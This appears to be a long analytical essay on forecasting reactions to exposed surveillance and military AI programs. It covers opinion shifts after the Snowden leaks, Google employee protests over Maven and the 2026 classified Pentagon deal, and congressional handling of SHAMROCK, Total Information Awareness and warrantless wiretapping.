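In July 2013, for the first time, more people worried about civil liberties than about security. The share more worried about civil liberties had risen from 32 percent in 2010 to 47 percent. The 2010 figure is a fair baseline because it matches the average of the eleven surveys from 2004 to 2010. But no survey took place in the nearly three years between the 2010 survey and the first one after the leak, so some of the rise may have come before the leak. CBS News polls, which PollingReport collects, are useful here because the first one took place within days of the exposure.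 The share who thought the government had gone too far in infringing on privacy rose from 36 percent in June 2013 to 45 percent the next February, so the continuing disclosures probably caused much of the change in opinion.

Quinnipiac University asked registered voters almost the same question as Pew and found a bigger rise, from 25 percent in January 2010 to 45 percent in July 2013. The rise was bigger mostly because Quinnipiac's first poll came just after a man tried to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009. Pew's figure that January was also low, at 27 percent. Forecasters who use a poll taken just after a scare as their baseline will overestimate the effect of the next exposure.

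### Two exposures that moved nothing

The press had already exposed NSA surveillance programs twice. In December 2005 it revealed that the agency was listening to some Americans' international calls without warrants, and in May 2006 that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions. Pew's civil-liberties figure did not change after the first story. The second made no visible difference to the share of people who put investigating terrorism ahead of privacy, which was 65 percent in January 2006 and 65 and 67 percent in two polls that May.

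Party loyalty explains public opinion on the phone-records programs better than a lack of attention does. In 2006, 33 percent of Americans followed the phone-records story very closely, compared with 27 percent for the similar story in 2013. Republicans and Democrats changed sides between those years, as the White House passed from George W. Bush to Barack Obama.

| View (percent, 2006 → 2013) | All | Republicans | Democrats |
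|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA program is acceptable | 51 → 56 | 75 → 52 | 37 → 64 |
| I would feel my privacy had been violated | 57 → 63 | 28 → 68 | 77 → 53 |
| The media should report secret anti-terror methods | 47 → 47 | 26 → 43 | 59 → 45 |

The first two comparisons are imperfect because the questions changed. The 2006 question about acceptability described listening to suspects' calls without court approval, while the later one described collecting everyone's records with court approval. The subject of the privacy question changed from phone companies handing over records to the government collecting phone and internet data. But the swing also appears in the question about the media, where the national figure stayed at 47 percent.

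In 2006 most Republicans defended their president's program and most Democrats opposed it, and few had reason to reconsider. In 2013, under a Democratic president, opinion shifted a long way among Republicans and also shifted among some Democrats. Pew Research Center's *Few See Adequate Limits on NSA Surveillance Program* (2013) reports that between 2010 and July 2013, the share more worried about civil liberties than about security rose from 20 to 55 percent among Republican-leaning voters who agreed with the Tea Party, a movement hostile to federal power. It rose from 30 to 50 percent among liberal Democrats but didn't change among moderate and conservative Democrats.

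A change of president can move opinion as much as a leak does. On Quinnipiac's version of the question, concern for civil liberties rose from 32 percent of likely voters in September 2016 to 49 percent of registered voters in early February 2017. Between the two polls, Donald Trump took office and issued his first travel ban, but nobody exposed a comparable program. People who had trusted the previous administration with anti-terrorism powers probably trusted the new one less.

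### What people did differently

People can change their opinions without effort, so behavior should be a better test of how much they cared. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about NSA surveillance, national security and privacy* (2015) reports on surveys conducted between November 2014 and January 2015, in which 87 percent of American adults said they had heard of the surveillance programs. A quarter of those, or 22 percent of all adults, said they had changed how they used technology at least somewhat since the leaks. On a separate question, 34 percent of those who had heard of the programs said they had taken at least one step to hide information from the government, though changing a privacy setting on social media counted as a step.

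These answers rely on memory, and a question about surveillance may prompt people to describe themselves as careful. Two studies looked at people's online behavior instead of asking them about it.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, examined traffic to Wikipedia articles that might make a reader nervous about being watched. The articles covered 48 topics from a Department of Homeland Security list, according to The Standard's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds*. Penney used an interrupted time series, a design that fits one trend line before an event and another after it. In its usual form,

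$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 (t-T)D_t + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $Y_t$ is the number of views in month $t$, $T$ is the month of the event, and $D_t$ is 0 before it and 1 afterward. The coefficient $\beta_2$ measures the immediate drop and $\beta_3$ any change in the slope. Penney found both, with views down by nearly 30 percent. Traffic fell further still for the topics that survey respondents considered most sensitive, according to Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016).

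With this design, anything else that happened around June 2013 can be mistaken for an effect of the leaks. Interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news, and the Boston Marathon bombing took place seven weeks before the first Snowden story, so some readers would have stopped reading these pages anyway. Penney allowed for this by treating surges of traffic during wars as outliers and by comparing the sensitive articles with other groups of articles. That makes a real drop more believable, but it doesn't show that fear caused the whole 30 percent. It is also hard to tell from a change in slope whether people were still afraid or had lost interest in the subject. Several scholars Penney cites expected any such effect to be temporary.

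*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) found that Google searches for terms that might get a user into trouble with the government fell after the leaks. The study used Google Trends to follow 282 search terms in eleven countries, each of which independent raters had scored for sensitivity. According to Priceonomics, the list combined words that a government agency monitored on social media with more neutral ones for comparison.

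The fall in searches was small. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the New Zealand statistics blog StatsChat, accepted that the fall was real but called it a "wild exaggeration" to report that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. Google Trends also measures a term's share of all searches, so its score can fall even if as many people look it up as before. Summaries of the study differ on other countries. StatsChat describes a change only in the United States, while Priceonomics reports that users abroad cut back even on personal terms, such as "escorts", that Americans kept searching for.

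These effects differ in size by a factor of ten or more, depending on what the researchers measured. A forecaster can expect about a fifth of the public to report changing their habits after a very large disclosure. Most people's actual behavior will change much less, and mostly on topics where they think somebody is watching.

### A rule for size and duration

Of three large NSA exposures, one shifted general attitudes by about 15 points and the other two had roughly no effect. All three were major national stories, so the chance of such a large shift after an ordinary exposure is lower than one in three. A reasonable starting estimate is a shift of 0 to 5 points, with perhaps a one-in-six chance of 10 or more. That chance should be higher if the opposition is hostile to the program and the governing party is divided over it. Approval of the program itself can fall by about 10 points, but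 this may take half a year.

The shift in general attitudes after the Snowden leaks didn't start to fade at once. CBS and Quinnipiac both recorded their highest figures of the period in early 2014, about eight months after the first story. By September, Pew's figure was only 3 points above its baseline. A simple way to describe this is to let a shift of $S_0$ points hold steady for $d$ months, while new revelations keep coming, and then lose half its remaining size every $h$ months:

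$$S(t) = S_0 \times 2^{-(t-d)/h} \quad \text{for } t > d.$$

With $d=8$, a fall from 15 points to 3 over the next seven months implies a half-life $h$ of about three months. If the remainder was really 6 points, and sampling error made it look like 3, $h$ would be about five months.

The September 2014 reversal was probably faster than usual. The Hill's *Poll* links it to fear of ISIS and to waning attention to the NSA. A new threat can greatly weaken opposition to an exposed program by making the program look useful. After the attacks in Paris and San Bernardino, concern for civil liberties fell below its pre-Snowden level. Six months is a more cautious guess for $h$ when no such threat appears.

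Suppose a single newspaper story about a secret program raises concern by 6 points, and the effect holds for one month before fading with a half-life of six months. A year after the story, $6\times2^{-11/6}$, or 1.7 points, would remain. If new documents kept the effect at 6 points for eight months, 3.8 points would remain after a year. Both changes would be within the margin of error when comparing two ordinary polls.

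Some effects last longer. Approval of the NSA program was still only 42 percent in spring 2014. Young people also kept a little more of their concern than others did. The share of adults under 30 who worried more about civil liberties rose from 40 percent in 2010 to 60 percent in July 2013, and Pew Research Center's *Views of Government’s Handling of Terrorism Fall to Post-9/11 Low* (2015) puts it at 43 percent after the December attacks. Among people over 65, it rose from 26 to 33 percent, then fell to 15. Awareness of surveillance may last longer than disapproval of it. In 2018, 82 percent of Americans told Monmouth University that their government monitors or spies on citizens, but there is no comparable figure from before the leaks.

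Official promises of reform did little to change public opinion. In January 2014, Obama announced changes to the NSA program in a speech given during a Pew survey. Approval of the program was no different in the interviews after the speech, and half the public had heard nothing about the changes.

This decline in public concern is a poor predictor of policy. The House of Representatives narrowly rejected limits on phone-record collection in July 2013, when concern was near its peak, and Congress restricted the collection only in 2015, after concern had subsided.

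### Where opinion on AI starts

Americans were already wary of AI in March 2026, even without a leak. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults that month and found that 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 percent in April 2025. The share who expected more good fell only from 38 to 34 percent, so most of the rise matched a fall in the share with no opinion. Eighty percent were very or somewhat concerned about AI, and 76 percent thought businesses weren't open enough about how they use it.

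This trend complicates any before-and-after comparison. If expectations of harm keep rising by 11 points a year, two polls taken six months apart will differ by 5 or 6 points even if nothing comes to light between them. A forecaster has to subtract the trend before attributing the remaining change to an exposure, and the trend could speed up or stop.

It is unclear whether opinion can shift more or less when the public is already wary. It may shift less, because few people are left to persuade and an exposure only confirms what suspicious people already assumed. The share of people who find businesses too secretive about AI hardly changed in a year when expectations of harm rose sharply, which is consistent with that share being near its ceiling.

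On the other hand, people who already distrust a technology are less likely to give its owner the benefit of the doubt. The 2013 figures support both views. The youngest age group was the most worried about civil liberties beforehand and moved more than any other age group, but Tea Party supporters, who were among the least worried political groups, moved further than anyone.

Forecasts of how far opinion would move disagree much less when they specify a survey question. The Snowden disclosures raised concern for civil liberties from 32 to 47 percent, multiplying the odds by about 1.9. The same change in odds would raise general concern about AI only from 80 to 88 percent, but it would raise the share who are *very* concerned from 38 to 54 percent. Americans split 45 to 44 percent in favor of the military's use of AI in surveillance, and opposition would rise from 44 to 60 percent. These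 estimates assume that the exposure is on Snowden's scale and that opinion on AI responds in the same way. They suggest that an exposure would change how strongly people feel and what they think of particular uses more than it would increase general unease, which is already widespread.

The benefits office is in Europe, so its forecaster would need a local baseline and should treat the American numbers as a rough guide to the size of any shift. A story about one agency would probably have no detectable effect on general attitudes to AI a year later. Opinion on whether officials may use software to read claimants' emails could move much further, but probably nobody polled people on that question before the newspaper published the manual.

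## When employees revolt and when they win

People who build a secret program can refuse to work on it, organize their colleagues or quit, and their employer may have to respond within weeks, whereas voters who dislike the program can do little until the next election. After Google employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing drone video, Google gave up the contract. In April 2026, employees sent a letter opposing a much broader Pentagon deal, and Google signed the deal the same day.

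A forecast about a revolt needs separate estimates of whether the company will withdraw and whether the program will end. Google left Maven, but the program continued and grew.

### How Google left Maven

The Pentagon set up Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. The software picked out vehicles and other objects in up to 38 categories and could track people as they came and went, according to *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. Google signed an 18-month contract that September and supplied machine-learning tools. The military reportedly began using the system against ISIS in December.

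Maven's existence was public, and more than 100 companies attended an industry event about it in October 2017. But the Pentagon would not name its suppliers, and Google's role stayed hidden for months, even from many of its employees. Those employees found out when someone shared information about the project on an internal mailing list, about a week before Conger and Cameron published the story in March 2018. Google replied that the work was a pilot on unclassified data, and that the software only flagged images for human review and was for "non-offensive uses only".

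Google employees wrote to chief executive Sundar Pichai that the company "should not be in the business of war", according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project*. They asked him to cancel the Pentagon contract and adopt a policy against ever building warfare technology. More than 3,000 people had signed the letter by April. In May about a dozen employees were resigning, according to Gray's (2018) *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*. Some objected to the work itself, while others were angry about the lack of transparency and how managers had treated their concerns.

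On June 1, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff there would be no follow-on contract. By then the letter had more than 4,000 signatures, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Greene explained that the backlash had been "terrible for the company", according to an account reproduced in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). The protesters had asked Google to cancel the existing contract, but Google let it run to its scheduled end in March 2019.

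Google told employees that Maven was "only" a $9 million project, but leaked messages showed that executives hoped it would grow to $250 million a year and lead to other defense work, according to The Intercept (2019). Google therefore gave up more than the pilot's price suggests, though most of that was revenue it had not yet earned.

Google also published AI principles in which it pledged not to build weapons or surveillance technology that violated international norms. It did not renounce all military work, and it continued to pursue Pentagon business in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

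### How Maven continued without Google

Google's withdrawal was incomplete. Another technology company took over its share of the work. According to The Intercept, a Google executive told staff in 2019 that this company, which he didn't name, would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud servers.

By 2022 the Pentagon was splitting up Maven and moving parts of it to its central AI office (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). The data-analysis company Palantir became the main supplier. In 2024 it won a five-year contract to extend the software to thousands of users at five military commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). More than 100,000 people were using it by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and Poland bought it in November (Adamowski,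 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

Maven also does more than it did in 2018. The Pentagon's AI chief told Croxton (2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*) that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" other tools for analyzing data. The US military has used it to select targets in the conflict with Iran, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*.

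Google meanwhile returned to defense work. In December 2022 it and three other companies won shares of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. In February 2025 it deleted the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. The pledge had been the employees' most visible gain, and it lasted less than seven years. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and a co-author cited global competition for leadership in AI. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* describes these steps.

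The benefits office in the running example could lose its American vendor in the same way, if the vendor's engineers revolted and the company pulled out. But the office could rent a similar model from another company within months. Parliament would not have ended the program, so the revolt would not count as a policy reversal.

### Dragonfly, Nimbus and Microsoft

In August 2018, two months after the Maven decision, news reports revealed that Google was secretly building Dragonfly, a censored search app for China. About 1,400 employees signed a letter demanding more transparency, and several resigned. Google's privacy staff objected that the developers had used search data from a Chinese website without a proper review, and the developers lost access to the data. Vice President Mike Pence publicly told Google to stop the project. In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that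 the company had terminated Dragonfly. Because Dragonfly was Google's own product, the program ended when the company stopped working on it.

Google employees had much less success against Project Nimbus, a 2021 contract worth $1.2 billion under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government. In April 2024 protesters occupied Google offices in New York and California, and the company fired about 50 people. Nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter that year asking Google to drop its military contracts, according to TIME, but Google kept them.

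Even a sympathetic executive would have had trouble leaving Nimbus. The contract barred both companies from shutting down their services or denying them to particular government bodies, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). Google says the work isn't aimed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks, but leaked training materials showed that Israel's defense ministry could use Google's tools for face detection and object tracking.

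Microsoft employees had protested for more than a year against the company's contracts with the Israeli military. In August 2025, journalists revealed that an Israeli intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of a huge number of phone calls by Palestinians. Protesters occupied the office of Microsoft's president that month, and the company fired several of them. But in September, Microsoft cut off some of the unit's cloud and AI services because its review found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and its terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. It kept its other Israeli contracts. The unit reportedly planned to move the recordings to Amazon.

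### The classified deal of April 2026

On April 27, 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked CEO Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. More than 20 directors and vice presidents were among them, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They argued that because the military's classified networks are cut off from the internet, Google could not know how anyone used its Gemini models there or stop forbidden uses.

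Google signed at 4 p.m. that day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The contract lets the Pentagon use the models for "any lawful government purpose". It includes a statement that Google does not intend them for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions, and it agreed to adjust its safety filters on request. A lawyer cited by The Decoder said the statement has no legal force, because the Pentagon could ignore it without breaching the contract.

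A week later the letter had about 1,000 signatures, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026). Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees in early 2018 and now has more than twice as many, so the share who signed fell from nearly 5 percent in 2018 to about half a percent. Some of the drop reflects ignorance rather than consent. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues hadn't heard of the deal or the letter, because management had never clearly announced that it was negotiating.

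Some employees tried to persuade senior figures directly. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, organized a petition asking Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to oppose the deal, and more than 250 DeepMind employees signed it. Turner also drafted 25 pages of alternative contract terms and oversight rules. According to his account in Transformer, Hassabis passed them to senior policy staff, who never replied. Turner thinks Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave, but this is untested because Dean doesn't seem to have made the threat.

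Turner resigned, and so did Mayrhofer, a Google director whose departure Collins (2026) covered in June in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. Mayrhofer, a pacifist, wrote that the agreement left "the only choice to resign", according to People Matters. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who worked on power grids, stopped working the day after Google announced the contract, using up sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) gives her reasons. These departures were months apart, and none changed the contract.

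Employees did win a concession that autumn. Google staff had signed agreements that barred them for life from disparaging the company, and DeepMind researchers complained that this could silence warnings about AI risks, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Breese reported that in early November an executive told UK staff that Google wouldn't enforce the clause against people who criticized it after leaving. Google gave up very little, but the change may make exposure more likely because former employees can now speak with less fear of a lawsuit.

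### Management's case for the contract

Google's management told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. It called the deal an extension of an existing agreement and said it remained committed to human oversight of weapons and opposed to domestic mass surveillance. It could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, and that refusing them might bring legal and commercial trouble. The Pentagon held that private companies should not dictate how a government uses its tools in wartime.

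Maven's history strengthens this case. Google's refusal in 2018 moved the business to Palantir, whose executives have shown no similar discomfort, so it did not keep AI out of drone warfare. Judged only by what the military does with AI, the protest arguably achieved little. But the employees also objected to contributing to the work themselves, and a company's withdrawal satisfies that objection even if the program continues.

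Management's case is weaker when it asks staff to trust its judgment. According to The Next Web, Liguori told Bloomberg in April that the main response to workers' concerns had been to encourage them to trust leaders to sign good contracts. A contract with no veto and no enforceable limits gives them little reason for that trust. Hassabis has also said that DeepMind's principles have not changed, which is hard to reconcile with the blog post he co-wrote when Google deleted its pledge.

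### Why the same tactic failed

One DeepMind researcher told Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, that leverage has always meant making controversial projects too expensive to continue. Written as an inequality, a company that cares only about costs withdraws when

$$nr + D > V + G,$$

where $n$ is the number of people it expects to lose, $r$ the cost of replacing each one, $D$ the damage from bad publicity and delays, $V$ the value of the contract, including later business, and $G$ any penalty for leaving.

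If replacing an engineer costs $500,000, the dozen who left over Maven cost Google $6 million, less than the $9 million pilot. If one in twenty of the 4,000 signers had left, the cost would have been $100 million. That is still less than the $250 million a year that executives hoped for, so the damage to Google's reputation probably mattered more than the resignations. In 2026, one in twenty of the 1,000 signers would be 50 people. Even at $10 million each, which may be reasonable for leading AI researchers, losing them would cost $500 million, but The Next Web puts the classified AI market at tens of billions.

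The following cases are too few to settle which of these terms matters most, but they do rule out some simple explanations.

| Case | Staff action | What withdrawal meant for the company | Company's decision | What happened to the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, 2018 | Over 4,000 signatures, about a dozen resignations | Not renewing a small contract | Withdrew | Grew with other suppliers |
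| Dragonfly, 2018 | About 1,400 signatures, several resignations | Dropping an unreleased product | Ended the project | Ended |
| Nimbus, 2024 | Petitions and sit-ins | Breaking a contract that barred withdrawal | Stayed and fired about 50 people | Continued |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Petitions and sit-ins | Cutting some services to one customer | Withdrew in part | Reportedly planned to move to Amazon |
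| Google's classified deal, 2026 | About 1,000 signatures, at least three resignations | Giving up a growing market and risking retaliation | Signed and stayed | Went ahead |

A former employee who had quit over Maven told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting have weakened tech workers. This fits the defeats of 2024 and 2026 but not the case of Microsoft, which cut off the intelligence unit even though it laid off about 15,000 people in 2025 and fired protesters. The argument is also weaker for leading AI researchers, who can easily find other jobs. A weak labor market probably makes fewer people willing to sign under their own names. About a third of the early signers in 2026 asked to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation.

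Google also made it harder for employees to organize. The same former employee told Nolan that after Maven, Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. When Liguori posted news articles about Nimbus in internal channels, moderators deleted those containing the word "genocide". These restrictions probably help explain why fewer people signed the letter in 2026. It's less clear that more signatures would have changed the result, because Google signed the deal within hours of receiving the letter. In 2018 the protesters had three months to gather support before Greene's announcement, and the contract didn't expire for another nine months.

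Having rival suppliers doesn't by itself explain much about whether employees win. Google had rivals in 2018 too, and Microsoft withdrew in 2025 even though Amazon could take over the work. But the Pentagon announced agreements with Google and six other companies at about the same time in 2026, according to AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026), so Google would have stood out by refusing. Rivals are a much better predictor of whether the program will survive. If another company can do the job, a revolt at one supplier will usually only delay it.

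Pressure from the US government is probably the biggest difference between 2018 and 2026. The Pentagon didn't punish Google for leaving Maven. By April 2026 it had designated the AI company Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" for refusing similar terms, and Google's executives could see what might happen if they refused too. Two other cases are consistent with this explanation. American politicians opposed Dragonfly, which helped the protesters, and Microsoft's customer was a foreign intelligence unit that couldn't threaten Microsoft's American business in the same way. But Google faced no comparable threat from the US government over Nimbus and kept the contract anyway, so protesters can also lose without such pressure.

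Automation of staff work is the hardest explanation to test because automation and layoffs have increased over the same years, so these cases can't separate their effects. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that resistance is harder to organize as AI reduces headcounts, and companies may worry less about losing engineers they expect to replace. But automation could also give a few employees more power, because a company that needs only a small group to build its best models will suffer more when several of them leave together.

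How easily the company could get out fits all five cases better. Google could leave Maven by letting the contract expire, and it could drop Dragonfly before any customer depended on it. Microsoft could disable a few services and cite its own terms. Leaving Nimbus would have meant breaking the contract, and refusing the 2026 deal would have meant defying the Pentagon. Forecasters should still be careful with this pattern, because it is easy to find an explanation that fits five outcomes once they are known.

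DeepMind's UK staff are trying to regain leverage through a union. In a May vote limited to Communication Workers Union members, 98 percent of voters backed a bid for recognition that would cover about 1,000 people in London. They want Google to restore its old pledge, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. They also planned research strikes, in which staff would stop work on core products such as Gemini. Google replied that employees at large had not voted to unionize. A strike is a more credible threat than a petition because it could delay a product without anyone resigning, but none of the five cases tests this.

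### A checklist for employee leverage

In three of the five cases, the company withdrew at least partly. These protests are famous, and the sample leaves out quiet petitions that failed, so a more reasonable starting estimate is a one in three chance that a large staff protest will lead to some withdrawal within a year. If the company would lose little by withdrawing and the government is neutral, the chance might be one in two. If the government is threatening to punish companies that refuse, 5 percent seems about right. These figures are judgments, and the following questions help to adjust them.

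- Can the company leave by doing nothing, for example by letting a contract expire or by not launching a product? If it would have to break a contract, lower the estimate.
- How do the contract and the business likely to follow from it compare with the cost of losing the people who might actually quit? Count signatures as a share of the workforce, and give more weight to people whose departure would delay a product.
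- Did staff find out before the company committed itself, and can they still reach one another through internal channels or a union?
- Do leaked documents show that the customer is breaking a rule that the company has published and still upholds?
- Will the company's home government punish it for leaving, or would politicians welcome the decision?
- Could another supplier take over within a year? If so, the program will probably survive even if the revolt succeeds. In none of the four cases with an outside customer did a staff protest end that customer's program.

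## Whether governments end, change or legalize exposed programs

A staff revolt can deprive a program of its supplier, but only the government that runs the program, or a legislature or court with power over that government, can end it. Congress's responses to exposed programs have varied widely. In 2003 it cut off money for a Pentagon data-mining project ten months after the first critical headlines. After newspapers revealed in 2005 that the NSA was wiretapping Americans without warrants, Congress took two and a half years to settle the matter, then legalized most of the program.

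### Five possible outcomes

| Outcome | What it means | Example | Policy reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended | The agency stops the activity | New Orleans police stop using Palantir's software, 2018 | Yes |
| Restricted | The activity continues, but a law or court forbids part of it | NSA collection of Americans' phone records, 2015 | Yes |
| Renamed or moved | Another office continues the work, often with the same contractors | Total Information Awareness, 2003 | No |
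| Legalized | A new law permits what the agency was already doing | NSA wiretapping without warrants, 2008 | No |
| Unchanged | The activity continues under the same rules | NSA collection from internet companies (PRISM) in the years after 2013 | No |

In practice, outcomes don't always fit one label. A law can legalize most of a program and forbid the rest, and a program that appears to have ended can reappear two years later in another agency. Whoever judges the forecast has to read the law, including its exemptions, and check where the program's money and contractors went.

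### Two programs that ended before the public heard of them

The main US law on intelligence surveillance grew out of two NSA programs that had already ended when the public learned of them. The Senate's Church Committee investigated both in 1975 and described them in *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*.

Under SHAMROCK, three telegraph companies gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of millions of international telegrams, starting in August 1945. In later years analysts reviewed about 150,000 of these messages a month. Under MINARET, the NSA searched the messages it intercepted for names on a watch list. Between 1967 and 1973 that list included about 1,200 Americans, most of them submitted by the FBI. Officials wanted to know whether foreign governments were behind the antiwar and civil rights movements, but the committee found no evidence of significant foreign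 support.

The watch list ended because of a criminal case. Assistant Attorney General Henry Petersen discovered it while checking whether intelligence agencies had eavesdropped on criminal defendants. In October 1973 he and the attorney general concluded that the list was of "questionable legality", and the NSA stopped targeting Americans by name. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ended SHAMROCK in May 1975. The NSA said it ended because the telegrams were no longer a valuable source and the risk of exposure had increased.

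Exposure therefore did not end either program, though the fear of it helped to end SHAMROCK. This matters for a forecast because, if agencies quietly drop the programs they value least when exposure looks likely, the programs still running when exposed will tend to be the ones they want to keep.

The committee nearly failed to find SHAMROCK. Its counsel, L. Britt Snider, recalls in *Unlucky SHAMROCK* that he made no progress for months. In May 1975 the committee received an approximately 800-page compilation of the CIA's own past abuses, which mentioned an office in New York for copying telegrams. The NSA stalled until August, when a leak to the *New York Times* made the matter public and gave the agency a reason to tell its side.

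The Ford administration then tried to stop the committee from publishing its report. Attorney General Edward Levi was especially worried that naming the telegraph companies might lead other firms to refuse to help in future. Snider had made the same argument to his boss, who rejected it. The committee voted to publish, largely along party lines.

Passing a law took longer but divided the parties less. Members of Congress had introduced surveillance bills since 1973, but none reached a vote in either chamber until 1978, according to *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (1980), a law review note. That year the Senate passed its bill by 95 votes to 1. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978* (1978) contains the final text, which negotiators from both chambers settled in October.

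The act, usually called FISA, required the government to get an order from a new secret court before it wiretapped people inside the United States for intelligence purposes. To revive the watch list, an agency would have needed an order for each American on it. But the law did not cover most of the NSA's interception abroad, so it protected few people other than Americans at home.

### A program that Congress killed and funded in the same paragraph

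John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been Ronald Reagan's national security adviser, proposed Total Information Awareness (TIA) after the September 11 attacks. Its software would search government files and private records, such as credit card purchases, emails and travel bookings, for signs of terrorist plans. Poindexter first meant to classify the project but made it public to attract new ideas, according to Government Executive's *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels* (2006).

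DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, hired Poindexter to run the work. The programs that could feed into TIA had $137.5 million in fiscal 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*. Technology reporters had written about TIA before the columnist William Safire attacked it in November 2002. Safire reminded readers that a jury had convicted Poindexter of felonies over the Iran-Contra affair, in which the Reagan administration secretly sold missiles to Iran. An appeals court had overturned the convictions.

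Congress demanded a detailed report by May 2003. In July, newspapers revealed that Poindexter's office was also studying a market where analysts could bet on likely terrorist attacks, and he had to resign within two weeks. Senator Ron Wyden led the opposition to the program, and in September Congress eliminated its funding (Government Executive, *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness*, 2003).

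The law, printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), barred all departments from spending on TIA or any successor. But it exempted "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence on terrorism, which a classified annex described. Agencies could use these tools only in military operations abroad, or in foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who weren't US citizens.

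In *TIA Lives On* (National Journal, 2006), the reporter Shane Harris used internal documents and unnamed intelligence sources to trace what happened next. Two of the most important parts of TIA had moved to a research unit at NSA headquarters, often under the same contracts. The prototype that tied the tools together was renamed "Basketball", and a project to help analysts anticipate attacks was renamed "Topsail". A contractor told its staff that TIA "has been terminated and should be referenced in that fashion".

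The new managers dropped both a multimillion-dollar effort to build privacy protections and the audit trails that would have recorded any misuse, Government Executive reported. In February 2006, Wyden asked intelligence chiefs at a public hearing whether Poindexter's projects were continuing elsewhere. The director of national intelligence and the head of the FBI said they didn't know. Michael Hayden, who had recently run the NSA, would answer only in closed session, according to the transcript in Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside the National Security Agency*.

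Congress closed Poindexter's office and made it illegal to deploy the surviving tools on Americans in the United States, so Harris's claim that it had stopped the program "in name only" is a little too strong. By early 2006 Topsail was losing its funding too. Some of the tools crashed when NSA researchers first tried them on the agency's own data. Harris found no proof that the NSA used the tools in its wiretapping program, though Poindexter's former deputy thought it plausible.

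The ban on domestic use was a formal restriction, but the public could not check whether the NSA obeyed it. A forecaster could reasonably classify TIA as "moved" or "restricted", but as "ended" only for the first few months. The same could easily happen with AI systems, because a model, its data and its engineers can all move to another office under a new contract, and a law that names a program may not cover its components.

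### How wiretapping became legal

In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to monitor international calls and emails of people in the United States without the court orders that FISA required. The press revealed this in December 2005. Within three weeks, the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Conduct Warrantless Electronic Surveillance to Gather Foreign Intelligence Information* (2006) examined whether ambiguities in the statutes or the president's constitutional powers could justify the monitoring. The administration relied on both arguments.

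A federal judge in Detroit ruled against the NSA's surveillance program in August 2006 and ordered it to stop. An appeals court suspended that order on October 4 while it considered the case. By then the House had passed a bill to give the government more flexibility in such surveillance in exchange for more reporting to Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electronic Surveillance Modernization Act, as Passed by the House of Representatives*. The bill never became law. In July 2007 the appeals court dismissed the case because the journalists, lawyers and others who had sued couldn't prove, without secret evidence, that the NSA had listened to them.

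Democrats had won control of Congress in the meantime, but Congress still loosened FISA's rules. In August 2007 it passed a temporary law that allowed much of the surveillance, and in July 2008 it replaced this law with the FISA Amendments Act. Section 702 of the act lets agencies collect from American companies the messages of foreigners abroad, including their messages to and from Americans, without a warrant for each target. The secret court approves the general rules once a year. The act also protected phone companies from lawsuits over their earlier help.

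The telegraph companies had asked for the same protection in 1945. Officials gave them assurances instead, and warned them in 1949 that no administration could bind the next. Companies that supply AI to intelligence agencies will probably also ask for legal protection once an exposure puts them at risk, and lawmakers who want the program to continue have a reason to grant it.

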